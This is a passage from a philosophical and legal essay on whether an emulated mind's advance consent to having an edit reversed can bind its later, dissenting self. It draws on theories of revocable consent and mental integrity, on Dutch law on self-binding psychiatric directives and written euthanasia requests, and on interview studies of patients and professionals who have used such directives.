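Dougherty's argument depends on what usually happens to human beings, so its conclusion could be different for digital minds. He expects people's values to improve on the whole because people learn from experience. But an edit can change a mind's values without teaching it anything, as the accident in version B shows. He also thinks that being unable to commit in advance seldom harms people. It could often harm edited minds, because the edit itself makes a later refusal likely. Minds that would benefit from a temporary edit might avoid it for fear that they would never agree to have it undone.

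The argument from faulty memory hardly applies to Ines. She signed a document, both sides agree about what it says, and Dougherty observes that explicit contracts make it easy to know what somebody has agreed to. Her present dissent may even be harder to assess than her past consent, because the edited mind in version C sounds reasonable on every subject except music.

Antonio's problem, on the other hand, becomes much worse. A mind that gave somebody irrevocable permission to edit it could lose far more than privacy at home. A dishonest engineer who obtained one careless signature could alter the mind repeatedly, over its objections, and the permission would still be valid. That is a strong reason not to make all consent to editing irrevocable.

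It is a weaker reason against a narrow exception, such as one covering a single reversion on a fixed date, which the mind has recorded before witnesses and already tried once. Dougherty's method does not rule out such an exception, since he judges rules by their effects and accepts that some contracts should be irrevocable. But he also holds that people care more about keeping others out of their bodies and homes than about ensuring others can get in when wanted. If digital minds have the same priorities, they would probably rather risk losing a love of music than risk having someone edit them against their will. Dougherty says he can only speculate about how his second rule would work among humans, and there is even less evidence about minds like Ines.

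### Sun's case for keeping consent revocable

Sun bases her argument for revocability on the nature of consent to bodily interference, not on a comparison of rules. She begins with a video that went viral in 2013. A woman named Jessica stands in a harness at the edge of a cliff, about to swing a hundred metres down into a canyon. Terrified, she says she no longer wants to jump and begs her boyfriend Clayton not to push her. He promises not to, then pushes her and laughs. In a later interview, Jessica said she had told him earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and that she was glad he had. Sun still thinks he seriously wronged her.

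Jessica is less able to decide than the edited mind in version A, because fear has overwhelmed her. Dougherty might call her dissent ill-formed. Sun thinks a refusal can count even then, and she disagrees with him about the patient who begs the surgeon to stop. She would set high standards for giving consent and low ones for withdrawing it, because acting on someone's body without valid consent is a serious wrong, and holding back from someone who did consent is not a similar wrong. If her standards apply to Ines, the clinic should need much less evidence to accept the refusal than it needed to accept the signature.

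Sun's first argument is that nobody can know enough to give irrevocable consent. A person needs to know more when she has more to lose, and giving up the chance to withdraw raises the stakes. Jessica could watch dozens of videos and talk to friends who had made the jump, and still not know how she would feel on the edge. Sun compares her to someone who tries on a dress and agrees to wear it, unaltered, to a gala a year later. She may know everything about the dress, but by then she may be pregnant or have different taste. Sun still considers advance consent valid until the person withdraws it, which she may do because she then knows things she could not have known before.

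The signer knew more about her future self than the woman with the dress knew about hers, because the signer had ordered the main change in her own taste. But the edited mind has learned from a whole year, and this is the kind of knowledge Sun means. In version D there is also new information about the procedure. The argument is therefore strong in version D, moderately strong in version A, and weak in version C, where the edited mind cannot use whatever she has learned about the choice.

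Sun recognises that this first argument treats irrevocable consent as one more kind of uninformed consent. Her second argument would apply even to a person who knew everything. It relies on bodily integrity, which she defines, following the legal scholars Jonathan Herring and Jesse Wall, as the point of integration between a person's subjective experience and the rest of the world. Autonomy gives special weight to what people endorse when calm, but bodily integrity concerns how they experience their bodies at a particular moment. Sun thinks the power to consent protects both autonomy and bodily integrity, and that people have no authority to deprive their future selves of the means to protect their bodies.

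Sun illustrates the difference with a woman who has told her family that she would want treatment if she became suicidal, even against her will. The woman has a breakdown, and her family commit her to a hospital while she begs them not to. Sun accepts that they may be doing the right thing. But if autonomy were all that mattered, the woman's pleas would carry almost no moral weight, and her family would have no reason to feel guilty, as they do. Sun takes their guilt as evidence that they have infringed something of moral importance, even if they were justified.

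A sceptic can explain the guilt differently, since people also feel awful when they hold a screaming child still for an injection. Sun thinks children too have a claim to some control over what others do to their bodies, so she could explain both cases the same way. But we can't tell from the guilt alone whether the family infringed a right or merely did something distressing.

Sun's argument matters most for Ines in version C, where Dougherty's principle gives the edited mind little protection because her refusal is probably ill-formed. If Sun's argument covers minds as well as bodies, that refusal still counts, and staff who override it owe her a justification and perhaps an apology.

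Sun also considers the objection that her view prevents people from getting help with things they want but can't make themselves do. She replies in part that Jessica wanted to jump, which is different from being pushed. Even if that reply fails, the objection has less force in version A. Part of Jessica may still want to jump when she is on the cliff, so Clayton can claim to be helping that part of her. The clinic can't make the same claim, because the edited mind has no hidden wish for her old passion.

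### Are values more like a body or a possession?

Sun limits her conclusion to the body. She accepts that people can give irrevocable consent about property, as they do when they give a present. Reverting Ines needn't involve touching a body, so the edited mind can use Sun's argument only if her values are more like a body than like property.

Values resemble a possession in one respect. The signer treated her love of music as something she could store for a year and then collect, and the clinic may have a record of it on file. But the clinic can't return a passion to Ines the way a warehouse returns a piano. It has to change what she wants, and she has to live with the result. She also uses her values to judge whether a transfer is a good idea. A mind that gives someone control over its values may therefore lose the point of view from which it would have objected, whereas a person who gives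 away a piano can still regret it.

The closest legal idea is a right to mental integrity, which Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, describe as a right against certain kinds of nonconsensual interference with the mind. In their example, a well-meaning barista secretly puts a mild antidepressant in a gloomy customer's coffee. This seems worse than secretly giving a wheezy customer a mild asthma drug, or wrong in a different way, although both drugs interfere with the body to about the same degree. One possible explanation is that there is a separate duty not to interfere with people's minds. Douglas and Forsberg present the case for a legal right without claiming that it succeeds.

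*The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (Ligthart, 2025) notes that the European Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees respect for everyone's physical and mental integrity, and that the European Court of Human Rights finds similar protection in the right to private life. But courts have decided few cases, and scholars disagree about what the right to mental integrity covers.

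Their disagreement affects Ines directly. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno's *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, an early proposal for such a right, defines a violation as directly manipulating someone's neural signals without informed consent and causing physical or psychological harm. The edited mind in version A would then have to show that getting her music back would harm her, which is hard if her life with it was good. Ligthart rejects the harm requirement because it could allow someone to secretly stimulate people's brains to make them happier or more empathetic. He prefers a right against any significant mental interference without consent, which would cover a forced reversion. But he says governments may sometimes limit this right, for instance when treatment is medically necessary.

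*The Mystery of Mental Integrity* proposes a narrower account, on which a technology threatens mental integrity only if it bypasses a person's reasoning in ways that reliably alienate her from her own mental states. Reversion would bypass the edited mind's reasoning, but the restored mind would probably not feel alienated from her love of music, so on this account the clinic might not threaten her mental integrity. This is troubling, because an engineer could pass the same test by making sure that everyone he edited was content afterwards.

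Even Ligthart's broader definition is not enough to decide between Ines's two wishes, because it covers only interference without consent, and the clinic has a signed consent. Anyone who says the clinic lacks consent has already assumed that the refusal cancels the signature. The edited mind therefore needs an argument like Sun's for why a right over one's mind includes the power to withdraw consent.

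The reason for having the right matters here. Ligthart quotes Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, who argue that anyone who thinks people own their bodies has a compelling reason to think they own their minds. If the right is a form of ownership, the signer may be able to give up part of it for good, as owners can. Sun instead thinks people must be able to protect the place where they experience the world, and it is hard to see why that protection should cover the body but not the mind. The clinic would not avoid the problem by reverting Ines painlessly in her sleep. Douglas and Forsberg imagine an intruder who injects a sleeping stranger with a little harmless saline, and they think he wrongs her even though she notices nothing.

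Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel (2024), in *Neurorights in question*, consider a right to mental integrity superfluous, because concepts such as autonomy, manipulation and harm can explain most of the supposed violations. But the concept might be useful in Ines's case. The clinic is not manipulating or deceiving her, it may not be harming her, and Dougherty has argued that autonomy alone can't explain why her latest decision should count more than an earlier one. If reverting her in version A is wrong, an interest in controlling what happens to her own mind at the time may explain why.

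This extension of Sun's argument seems reasonable, but she does not discuss digital minds. Her examples are also persuasive partly because they involve visible terror, which is absent from a calm refusal in a clinic.

### Could the directive be a promise?

People can't take back promises at will. If Alfred promises to help a friend move house, he still has to help even if he later says he has changed his mind. The signer's defenders could therefore describe the directive as a promise, but they would need to say who promised what to whom.

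The clinic may have promised Ines that it would restore her. The person who receives a promise can normally release the one who made it, so Ines can release the clinic, and the edited mind is trying to do so. Only someone who denies that the edited mind is the Ines who received the promise can say that she has no power to release the clinic. The wife of Parfit's nobleman in effect makes this denial about her husband.

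Ines may instead have promised the clinic that she would go through with the reversion. In that case the clinic can release her, and it has little reason not to, because it loses nothing if she keeps her new values. It may even have a duty to release her. *Promises and Consent* (Heir, 2025) discusses the philosopher Hallie Liberto's view that some promises give others too much control over a person's life. If a friend promises you that she will have a child, you should not hold her to it, because the decision ought to stay entirely hers. Liberto says the same of promises to have sex. A promise to let somebody change one's values seems to give away too much control in the same way.

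The legal philosopher Dori Kimel defends a more general duty of release, by which people in close relationships should often release each other from promises that turn out to be especially burdensome. In *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, Bagchi (2018) objects that Kimel's argument works when circumstances have changed, or somebody has learned something new about them, but not when the change is in the person who promised. By this reasoning, Ines has a better claim to release in version D, where engineers have discovered a new danger, than in version A, where only her values have changed.

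A promise to someone with a stake in the outcome would be harder to escape. Suppose Ines plays in a quartet and, before the edit, promised the other three that she would come back with her old passion. They turned down other players and kept their concert dates. They could reasonably refuse to release her from the promise, and she would wrong them by staying as she is.

They still could not force her to undergo reversion. Heir gives the example of a friend who promises to stay for dinner until ten and gets up to leave at nine. She is breaking her promise, but her host has no right to lock the door. A promise puts a duty on the person who makes it but does not give the other person permission to act on her body. Dougherty agrees that someone who promises never to withdraw her consent and then withdraws it has broken her word, but that others must respect her refusal.

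The promise could still create other obligations. Heir describes Ryan, who promises Emily a kidney and later changes his mind. Nobody may take the kidney, but if the point of the promise was Emily's health, Ryan may owe her some other help with it, such as caring for her after a transplant from another donor. The edited mind might likewise owe the quartet time to find a replacement, or another season of rehearsals, even if it took little pleasure in them.

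Heir thinks that most promises of sex are implicitly conditional on the person consenting at the time. If she doesn't, she owes nothing, not even an apology. He considers an unconditional promise possible but very unlikely, and thinks it would leave her with a duty to do the next best thing. The signer's directive fits better with the unconditional kind, because she wrote that it should hold even if she later refused.

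She could also have given the edited mind a reason to keep the promise. Dougherty suggests that Alfred could promise to mow his enemy's lawn for a year if he backs out. Similarly, Ines could have put down a large deposit that she would lose by refusing reversion. The edited mind would still make the final decision. A modest deposit would mainly test how much she cares, but the threat of losing a ruinous one would be hard to distinguish from force.

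### Could a contract make consent irrevocable?

To get what she wanted, the signer would need an arrangement that nobody can withdraw from, like a promise, and that also permits others to act, like consent. Some contracts combine these features, which is why Dougherty excludes them from his principle. For example, a landlord who signs a fixed lease lets a tenant use a flat and may be unable to take it back if he changes his mind.

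Bagchi explains that courts usually order a person who breaks a contract to pay money rather than to perform it. Courts also won't enforce some agreements at all, such as a contract to sell oneself into slavery or an employee's overly broad promise never to work for a competitor. Many lawyers regard such limits as paternalistic, because they restrict a person for her own good. Bagchi suggests that if we stop assuming a person's outlook stays the same throughout her life, we can see these limits as protecting a later self from an earlier one.

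She also thinks the law should leave room for people to change their minds, because reconsidering one's values is part of being a moral agent. This argument only partly supports the edited mind, since the mind's change of values did not begin with reconsideration.

Dougherty's account of leases explains why the exception is unlikely to cover Ines. He thinks consent should be irrevocable when the other party relies heavily on it and the person who gave it loses fairly little by being held to it. A tenant who has moved in would have to find another home if the landlord could back out, while the landlord only has to wait for his flat. The clinic does not depend on reverting Ines, and she would have to give up the outlook she now lives by. The quartet does depend on her, but its members could expect a court to give them compensation and leave her mind alone.

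## What does Dutch law do when patients resist their own earlier instructions?

A court would probably refuse to enforce the signer's directive as an ordinary contract. But legislators can create documents that bind people more tightly than a contract would, and the Dutch have done so twice. Psychiatric patients there can authorise compulsory care in advance. Very few other jurisdictions have legal provisions for this, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle and Scholten, 2023). People who fear dementia can also make a written request for euthanasia to be carried out once they can no longer ask for it. In both situations the patient may resist when the time comes, and doctors and courts have had to decide how much that resistance counts.

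### From Ulysses contracts to a statute

The Dutch ethicist Ron Berghmans made an early proposal for self-binding in *Ulysses contracts in psychiatry*. Under his proposal, staff could act on a patient's earlier agreement even if the patient was not dangerous enough for ordinary commitment. Berghmans set out ten basic requirements for these contracts. He concluded that they let a patient plan treatment ahead and choose his own balance between his welfare and his autonomy.

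Self-binding directives entered Dutch law in 2008 through Article 34a of the *Wet bopz*, the older commitment statute. The current rules are in the Compulsory Mental Health Care Act, the *Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2018), or Wvggz, which took effect on 1 January 2020. Parliament amended it through Staatsblad's *Wet van 29 september 2021* (2021), which was meant to simplify the Act's application and repair technical defects.

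### How a patient signs, uses and revokes a directive

A person aged sixteen or over can sign a directive if she can reasonably assess her own interests regarding care for her mental disorder, which is the Act's version of decision-making capacity. An independent doctor, or another expert of a kind the minister has designated, must state whether she has this capacity. She draws up the directive with the clinician responsible for her care.

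*Geconsolideerde tekst wetsvoorstel*, which combines the current Act with the government's proposed changes, sets out the contents of the directive. The patient and the clinician describe the circumstances in which she must receive compulsory care to prevent serious harm. They list the kinds of care staff may give, which can include medication, seclusion and admission to hospital, and set a maximum duration. They also state when the care must end, how long the directive remains valid, and which relatives or friends staff should contact. The directive comes with a care plan. The patient, the clinician and the institution's medical director date and sign it, and the medical director sends copies to others, including the public prosecutor.

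These signatures alone do not allow anyone to treat the patient against her will. The prosecutor must also obtain a care authorisation from a court, which has to examine her present situation. A first care authorisation ordinarily lasts six months at most, and the directive may set a shorter limit. GGZ Oost Brabant, a mental health provider, tells patients in a leaflet that a directive can make heavier intervention unnecessary, but that staff sometimes have to intervene more heavily than the patient has specified.

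The patient may change or revoke her directive before it expires, but she must follow the same formal procedure she used to make it. Saying "I take it back" during a psychotic episode therefore does not cancel it. If she is well, she can have an independent expert confirm her capacity and then withdraw the directive. The rule also seems to require the clinician and the medical director to sign the revocation, and its wording doesn't cover what happens if they refuse.

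Article 3:3 of the Wvggz allows staff to give compulsory care only as a last resort, when behaviour caused by a mental disorder leads to serious harm. There must be no voluntary care available and no less burdensome option that would work, and the compulsory care must be proportionate and likely to succeed. "Serious harm" includes a considerable risk of harm and covers serious psychological and financial damage as well as danger to life. The article makes no exception for patients with directives.

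That fits awkwardly with the purpose Berghmans had in mind. One psychiatrist interviewed by van Melle and Scholten described a patient whose directive was supposed to permit treatment before he met the serious-harm criterion. Yet under the government's proposed text, the circumstances in the directive must have arisen and the patient must also meet the ordinary criteria for compulsory care. These views can be partly reconciled, because the criteria require only a considerable risk of serious harm. A directive may explain why three sleepless nights, which would mean little in most people, are a reliable sign that this patient will soon be manic and in debt. On this reading, the directive helps to prove the risk that the law still requires.

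### Can a directive override a patient who has capacity?

Under the Wvggz, a patient's resistance has legal consequences even if she lacks capacity. If she is sixteen or over and resists, or if her official representative resists, the care becomes compulsory and staff need a legal basis such as a care authorisation or an emergency measure. If she gives no sign either way and a representative agrees for her, that agreement lapses as soon as she resists. Sun, who wants low standards for withdrawing consent, could approve of this part of the Act.

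A refusal is much harder to override when the patient has capacity. Article 2:1(6) requires staff to honour a patient's wishes about compulsory care, with two exceptions. The first applies if she cannot reasonably assess her interests in the matter. The second applies if her life is in acute danger, somebody else is at considerable risk of serious harm, or general safety is at stake. Neither this article nor the chapter on self-binding directives makes a further exception for people who have signed such a directive.

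A self-binding directive can support compulsory care for a patient who resists it and lacks capacity for the decision, but it cannot by itself override the refusal of a patient who has capacity at that moment. A court may still authorise care despite such a refusal if the patient's life is in acute danger or other people are at serious risk, whether or not she signed a directive.

No article states this conclusion explicitly, so it rests on several provisions read together. The explanatory notes to the government's proposed changes, the *Memorie van toelichting*, describe a directive as something a patient makes while competent, so that staff can take account of her wishes when she is unable to express them. This weakens the argument that the earlier wish should prevail because a directive also records the patient's wishes, which the Act tells staff to honour. The notes also explain that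 Article 2:1(6) exists partly so that carers can honour competent resistance where possible. The rule on revocation supports the same reading, since it would be strange to let a competent patient cancel her directive but force her to undergo treatment under it because she had not yet done the paperwork.

A patient's capacity can fluctuate. The explanatory notes describe a capacity assessment as a snapshot and add that strong fluctuations need not prevent a court from granting an authorisation. If the patient or her lawyer gives good reasons for disputing a finding of incapacity, the judge can decide based on the file and the clinician's statements at the hearing, or appoint an expert. The court may therefore grant the authorisation even if the patient seems lucid at the hearing.

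The Dutch test also concerns only the decision at hand, so a patient can fail it without the general loss of ability that Dworkin requires.

### Do the detailed rules defeat the purpose?

Writing about the 2008 legislation, Berghmans and van der Zanden (2012) argued in *Choosing to limit choice* that too many detailed rules threaten the patient empowerment that directives are meant to increase. Van Melle and Scholten consider the procedure under the newer Act still highly complex and lengthy.

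Under the general procedure for a care authorisation, a patient who asks in time can have the preparations suspended for two weeks while she and her family draw up a plan to avoid compulsory care. The medical director may refuse if the risk of serious harm makes the delay unacceptable, but must first give the patient and her representative a chance to be heard. The suspension is a sensible protection for someone who has never agreed to compulsion, but if a patient signed a directive because she loses control of her money within days of becoming manic, it could cause the delay she was trying to avoid.

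The formalities at signing are easier to defend. An independent check on capacity makes it harder for a tired family or an insistent doctor to get a patient's signature. A patient who is well can usually wait for the check, whereas delays do the most damage once a crisis has begun.

The proposed changes roughly follow this division. They would keep the formal signing procedure and add a shorter route to court for patients with directives. Once the responsible clinician believed the circumstances described in the directive had arisen and the ordinary criteria were met, the medical director would inform the patient, her representative, her lawyer and the prosecutor. A psychiatrist would report on her present condition, and the prosecutor would decide whether to apply to the court. After the application, the clinician could begin temporary compulsory care before the court ruled, provided the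 proposed authorisation included that kind of care.

The bill would also change Article 2:1(6), which now allows staff not to follow a patient's wish if she lacks capacity for the decision. Under the proposed text, they would also have to find that her wish went against her interests. This would give an incapable patient's objection more weight, even though the same bill would make directives quicker to use.

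None of this is in force yet. The government asked the Dutch Supreme Court for advice on the bill in May 2025 and received it that July (Hoge Raad, 2025). The bill is not on the health ministry's list of bills due in the lower house between the second quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027 (*wetgeving in te dienen bij de Tweede Kamer*, 2026). The existing procedure will therefore probably remain for some time, although the list could change.

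### Written requests for euthanasia

The euthanasia rules allow a doctor to act on a much graver instruction without a court's permission. In the Netherlands, ending someone's life at her request is a crime unless a doctor does it and meets the law's due-care criteria. *Written directive of decisionally incompetent patients* (Mevis, Bakker and colleagues, 2014) explains that the doctor must be satisfied, among other things, that the request was voluntary and well considered and that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. An independent doctor must also see the patient and give a written opinion. If the patient can no longer express her will, section 2(2) of the Euthanasia Act permits the doctor to rely on a written request from when she was competent, though the due-care criteria still apply as far as they can.

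Mevis and colleagues examined how criminal courts, medical disciplinary tribunals and the regional euthanasia review committees treated written euthanasia requests. They found that a request has more weight if it is specific and clear, and if the patient has kept it up to date and discussed it with her doctor. The Act does not require her to update it, but in one case a review committee found that a doctor who relied on an old directive had not met the criteria.

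The researchers also asked what should happen when a patient's later behaviour conflicts with her directive. If her capacity comes and goes, anything she does while competent can confirm the request or cast doubt on it, and any doubt takes priority. They cautiously concluded that even after she has permanently lost capacity, a doctor may not use the directive as a reason to ignore contrary behaviour. That behaviour may count against euthanasia so strongly that the doctor cannot meet the criteria.

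The study covered few cases, and its sample was skewed. Doctors report euthanasia to the review committees after carrying it out, so the judgments did not include cases in which a doctor saw resistance and decided not to proceed. The study shows how the authorities assessed doctors who went ahead, but much less about how often resistance led doctors to stop.

### The woman who got up

Two years later, a much harder case tested these rules. A 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease was living in a nursing home. While competent, she had signed a request for euthanasia that mentioned dementia and her wish not to live in such a home. The wording of a later version suggested that she expected to choose the moment herself. In the home, she sometimes said that she wanted to die and sometimes that it was too soon. Her doctor concluded that she was suffering unbearably and could no longer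 understand what euthanasia meant.

In April 2016 the doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her. During the later injections the woman moved to get up, and her relatives held her while the doctor finished. The review committee found that the doctor had not met the due-care criteria. It thought the written request was not clear enough and that the doctor should have stopped when the woman seemed to resist.

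Prosecutors then charged the doctor, the first such prosecution under the euthanasia Act. In September 2019 The Hague District Court decided that she was not punishable because she had met the criteria. Newspapers generally reported this as an acquittal. The court held that the woman's dementia was so severe that the doctor did not need to ask her again whether she wanted to die. Disciplinary tribunals had also criticised the doctor, mainly because the request was ambiguously worded.

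The Supreme Court ruled on both sets of proceedings on 21 April 2020. It left the criminal court's decision in place and set aside the disciplinary one. The court held that a doctor may follow an earlier written request from a patient with advanced dementia if the request covers the situation in which the patient can no longer express her will and the doctor meets all the other criteria. If the request is unclear, the doctor may use other evidence of what the patient intended to interpret it.

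Under the court's ruling, a doctor must still consider what the patient's present behaviour reveals about her condition, but need not treat it as a new decision that cancels her earlier request. Even when the request clearly covers advanced dementia, something she says or does may show that her condition differs from the one she had in mind when she wrote it, and the doctor may then be unable to follow the request. For example, a patient who asked to die because she expected constant distress might turn out to be cheerful and attached to the people around her.

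On this approach, some resistance will reveal very little. A woman who no longer understands where she is may pull her arm away from a needle whether it contains a vaccine or a lethal drug. Later in 2020 the review committees changed their guidance to doctors to match the rulings. Under the new guidance, a doctor may give a sedative beforehand if the patient is likely to become agitated, and need not discuss the time or method with a patient who cannot understand them.

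Sedation can remove the evidence the doctor is supposed to consider. If a patient would have fought the injection because she was afraid of dying, nobody will find out once she is asleep. A defender of the rulings can reply that the doctor should have studied her behaviour over the preceding weeks, which reveals more than a struggle over a needle. But this reply depends on how well the doctor observed her, which is hard to check afterwards because the doctor who interprets the behaviour usually also reports the death.

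Doctors rarely act on written euthanasia requests once a patient has advanced dementia. The review committees reported nearly 10,000 notifications of euthanasia for 2024, and fewer than ten concerned patients with advanced dementia whose doctors had relied on a written request.

### Ines under the two Dutch regimes

Neither law was written for an emulation or a change of values, but we can still ask what each would imply if its main conditions applied to Ines.

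In version A, the psychiatric rules give the clinic no power to revert her. She has capacity and nobody's life or safety is at risk, so staff must honour her refusal. Her directive would fail even without this rule, because an edit that worked as she intended is hard to describe as a mental disorder, and a calm life without much music is hard to describe as serious harm. One purpose of compulsory care under the Wvggz is to help a patient regain as much autonomy as possible, and the edited mind in version A still has hers. She could also formally revoke the directive at any time during the year, despite the words "whatever I then say".

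The euthanasia rules lead to the same result more directly. A doctor may rely on a written request only once the patient can no longer express her will. If a competent patient refuses euthanasia, no earlier document permits a doctor to kill her, however firmly she wrote that nobody should listen to her later. The edited mind in version A can express her will, so by analogy the directive would never take effect.

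Version D has the same outcome, but the new risk gives the edited mind a second protection, which would remain even if she lost capacity. A court considering compulsory care must also consider whether the care is safe and what long-term harm it could do. It would find it difficult to approve a procedure that has left other emulations with lasting dullness of feeling. Under the 2020 rulings, a doctor would also ask whether the signer's words covered the situation that had arisen, and she wrote them without knowing about this risk.

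In version B, the clinic could argue that losing her concern for her sister and two old friends is a serious harm, since the Act's definition includes serious non-material damage. It could add that an accidental loss of feeling is more like a disorder than the change she ordered was. Both arguments have some force, but she would still have capacity, so her refusal would prevent reversion. The clinic might then invoke the exception for protecting other people, arguing that her coldness is causing her sister serious psychological harm. That would stretch a rule meant for dangerous situations. If the argument succeeded, the clinic would be acting for the sister's sake, and the signer's directive would be irrelevant.

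The directive could have real legal force only in version C, where the edited mind cannot properly assess her interests in this decision, so staff need not honour her refusal. The directive alone would not be enough, because the clinic would still have to show serious harm. It might argue that being unable to recognise part of her past as her own is serious psychological damage. A court could accept this, but it could also point out that she is content and works well. Under the bill, the clinic would also have to show that her wish to stay as she is goes against her interests, which would make its task slightly harder.

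The euthanasia rules similarly bar a doctor from acting on a written request, however clear, unless the patient is suffering unbearably. The edited mind in version C is not suffering at all. On Dworkin's view of Margo, an earlier decision can govern even if the later patient is happy, whereas both Dutch regimes also require something to be seriously wrong with the patient's present condition.

If the clinic could show that, it would still have to interpret the signer's words. She expected a later self who understood her old love of music but no longer shared it, and she never mentioned a damaged mind like the one in version C. But someone who wanted the clinic to overrule even a clear-headed refusal would very probably want it to overrule a confused one, and the 2020 rulings allow a doctor to draw that kind of inference.

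The signer thus wrote her directive mainly for version A, where Dutch law would give it no effect. It would matter only after an accident she did not foresee. To get the guarantee she wanted, she would need a new kind of statute that let a competent person bind her later competent self.

### Legal permission and moral justification

Dutch law offers some support for the view of the edited mind's defenders that a competent refusal should prevail, since the legislature had considered patients who wanted to bind themselves and still protected their competent refusals. But a legislature has reasons for such a rule that have little to do with whose wish carries more moral authority. Capacity assessments can be wrong, hospitals have power over their patients, and a rule that let staff override competent people because they had once signed a directive would be easy to abuse. The same concerns would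 apply to a clinic that had edited a mind for money, and they would justify caution about enforcing Ines's directive even if the signer had the better moral claim.

Dutch lawmakers have not applied the rule everywhere, either. A separate statute governs compulsory care for people with dementia or intellectual disabilities, and the bill would not add an equivalent of Article 2:1(6) to it. In its advice, the Hoge Raad suggested that the government explain whether this was deliberate and, if so, why the two groups should be treated differently. If competent refusals were protected simply out of respect for persons, it would be hard to see why a diagnosis should matter.

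The signer's defenders should also be careful about relying on the euthanasia case. The criminal court had to decide whether the doctor deserved punishment, and it could spare her without finding that she had treated the woman well. The euthanasia Act also permits doctors to follow a written request but does not oblige them to. Mevis and colleagues found no case of anyone going to court to make a doctor carry one out. A doctor who cannot bring herself to act against the patient in front of her may refuse, even where Dutch law gives an earlier wish the most power.

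## What has been learned from self-binding directives in practice?

Few Dutch patients have signed a self-binding directive, and doctors seldom give compulsory care on the basis of one. Researchers therefore know much more about what people think of these directives than about what happens to patients who sign them. Most of the people they asked see self-binding as protection against an illness, which makes their answers harder to apply to Ines.

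### How often do Dutch courts act on a directive?

The *Ketenmonitor Wvggz 2023* (Ministerie van VWS, 2024), a health ministry-funded monitor of the Dutch compulsory care act, reports that courts issued 15,655 care authorisations in 2023. About three a month, or roughly 0.2 percent, relied on a self-binding directive, up from about two a month.

The figure covers court decisions, so it doesn't show how many people have signed a directive and never needed it, or what staff did once they had permission. *Trends in gedwongen opnames en zorg*, an analysis of Dutch court data from 2003 to 2023, notes that the Netherlands has no reliable national record of how often, or for how long, staff use compulsion.

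According to the monitor, in 2023 the authorities also suspended preparations for a care authorisation 757 times so that a patient could write a plan to avoid compulsion. Patients used this chance to avoid compulsory care about twenty times as often as courts acted on an advance request for it. The comparison is rough, because anyone facing compulsion may want to avoid it, while self-binding mainly suits people with recurrent crises.

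Van Melle and Scholten asked patients and professionals why so few people complete a directive. Many professionals have never heard of the option or know little about it. One patient was shocked to learn how long it had existed before anyone mentioned it. Others said psychiatrists describe directives as a lot of work for an uncertain result. Interviewees also thought many patients lack the motivation to plan ahead or don't understand their illness well enough to do so. Some worried that professionals might not see what a directive adds to two simpler documents in the newer Act, the plan for avoiding compulsion and a card listing the patient's preferences.

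Those who do sign may find the courts too slow. A nurse practitioner described a patient for whom everyone, including the court, agreed that care had to start at once, yet the authorisation took longer than the three days he thought it should have. For a first authorisation in an ordinary case, the monitor reports an average of almost 28 days between the medical director informing the patient and the prosecutor applying to the court, and nearly 13 more days for the court to rule. A manic episode can develop within days, and doctors may then have to turn to an emergency measure, which a mayor can order without any directive. Mayors ordered 8,672 of these in 2023.

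Low use of self-binding directives is poor evidence that patients dislike them, because many patients have never had a real opportunity to sign one, and when patients did sign one, staff may not have been able to use it in time.

### What do people with experience of directives report?

Between February 2020 and October 2021, Van Melle and her colleagues interviewed seven patients who had a directive, thirteen professionals with experience of directives, and one policy expert. They first approached psychiatrists at four large institutions, choosing them for their experience with directives. These psychiatrists suggested colleagues, and the professionals then passed an invitation to patients, who could volunteer. Three of the seven patients worked as peer experts, employed by a mental health institution to guide other patients.

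The interviewees could not include anyone who had considered a directive and refused to sign it, and were unlikely to include anyone who had signed one and fallen out with their psychiatrist. Van Melle and Scholten acknowledge that their interviewees probably viewed directives more favourably than other patients and professionals do.

Most of the patients named greater control as the main benefit. One said that a psychiatric assessment strips her of all her rights, and that a directive lets her keep a little autonomy. She had used hers to rule out one hospital because she knew too many people there. Another liked being able to tell people that she had planned the compulsory care herself, and said she "felt less small." A third said that her episodes never become dangerous enough for ordinary commitment, and that she wanted a directive so that staff could admit her anyway. The Dutch Act may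 not permit this, since it still requires serious harm.

Several interviewees thought that directives can also prevent compulsion. A patient who is becoming ill may agree to treatment when somebody reminds her of what she wrote. According to the policy expert, just having a directive gave some patients enough peace of mind to continue treatment at home.

The problems they described were mostly practical. One patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", which she admitted is hard to distinguish from the beginning of mania. Another patient's sister phoned the staff to say that things were going wrong. The staff had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right. Another woman had asked in her directive for medication immediately on admission, but she waited a week for it because her outpatient team had not told the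 ward about the directive.

Patients can also ask for things that doctors cannot or will not provide. A psychiatrist worried about helping a patient write a "sham wish list" that staff would discard if her psychosis took a slightly different form or her preferred drug ran out. One man had written that he wanted biperiden, a drug usually prescribed for the side effects of antipsychotics, for his psychotic episodes. His doctors didn't follow the instruction. He said that after twenty years he was done with psychiatrists.

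The interviewees did not raise the objections that philosophers discuss most, such as whether old consent expires or whether patients should be free to change their minds. Van Melle and Scholten think this suggests that these concerns don't apply in practice. Their interviews can't support that conclusion, because people who think an earlier self has no right to bind a later one are unlikely to sign a directive or help someone else write one.

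*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) makes the silence somewhat more informative by comparing research from the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. The German study, *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022), consisted of seventeen interviews with patients, relatives and professionals, plus a discussion among five researchers. German law does not let patients authorise compulsory treatment on their own terms, so the patients interviewed had not already committed themselves to the practice.

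In Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, people rarely worried about personal identity or outdated consent. The one major concern they shared with the ethical literature was that relatives or doctors might pressure a patient into signing. Most practical worries were also the same in all three countries, such as that staff might not find a directive in a crisis or might disagree about what it meant. The main differences concerned doctors' flexibility and the supply of hospital beds. German professionals were especially concerned that detailed instructions would restrict what they could do, perhaps because German law does not let them override a directive for the patient's own good. Dutch and British participants worried more about finding a bed. In 2021 there were 1.30 psychiatric beds per 1,000 people in Germany, 0.79 in the Netherlands and 0.34 in the United Kingdom.

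The agreement between countries is less independent than it looks, because the teams that did the original research also compared the results, through workshops and shared drafts. Still, people who live with these crises or treat them don't seem to spend much time on which self has authority, probably because they don't see a crisis as a contest between two equally good points of view.

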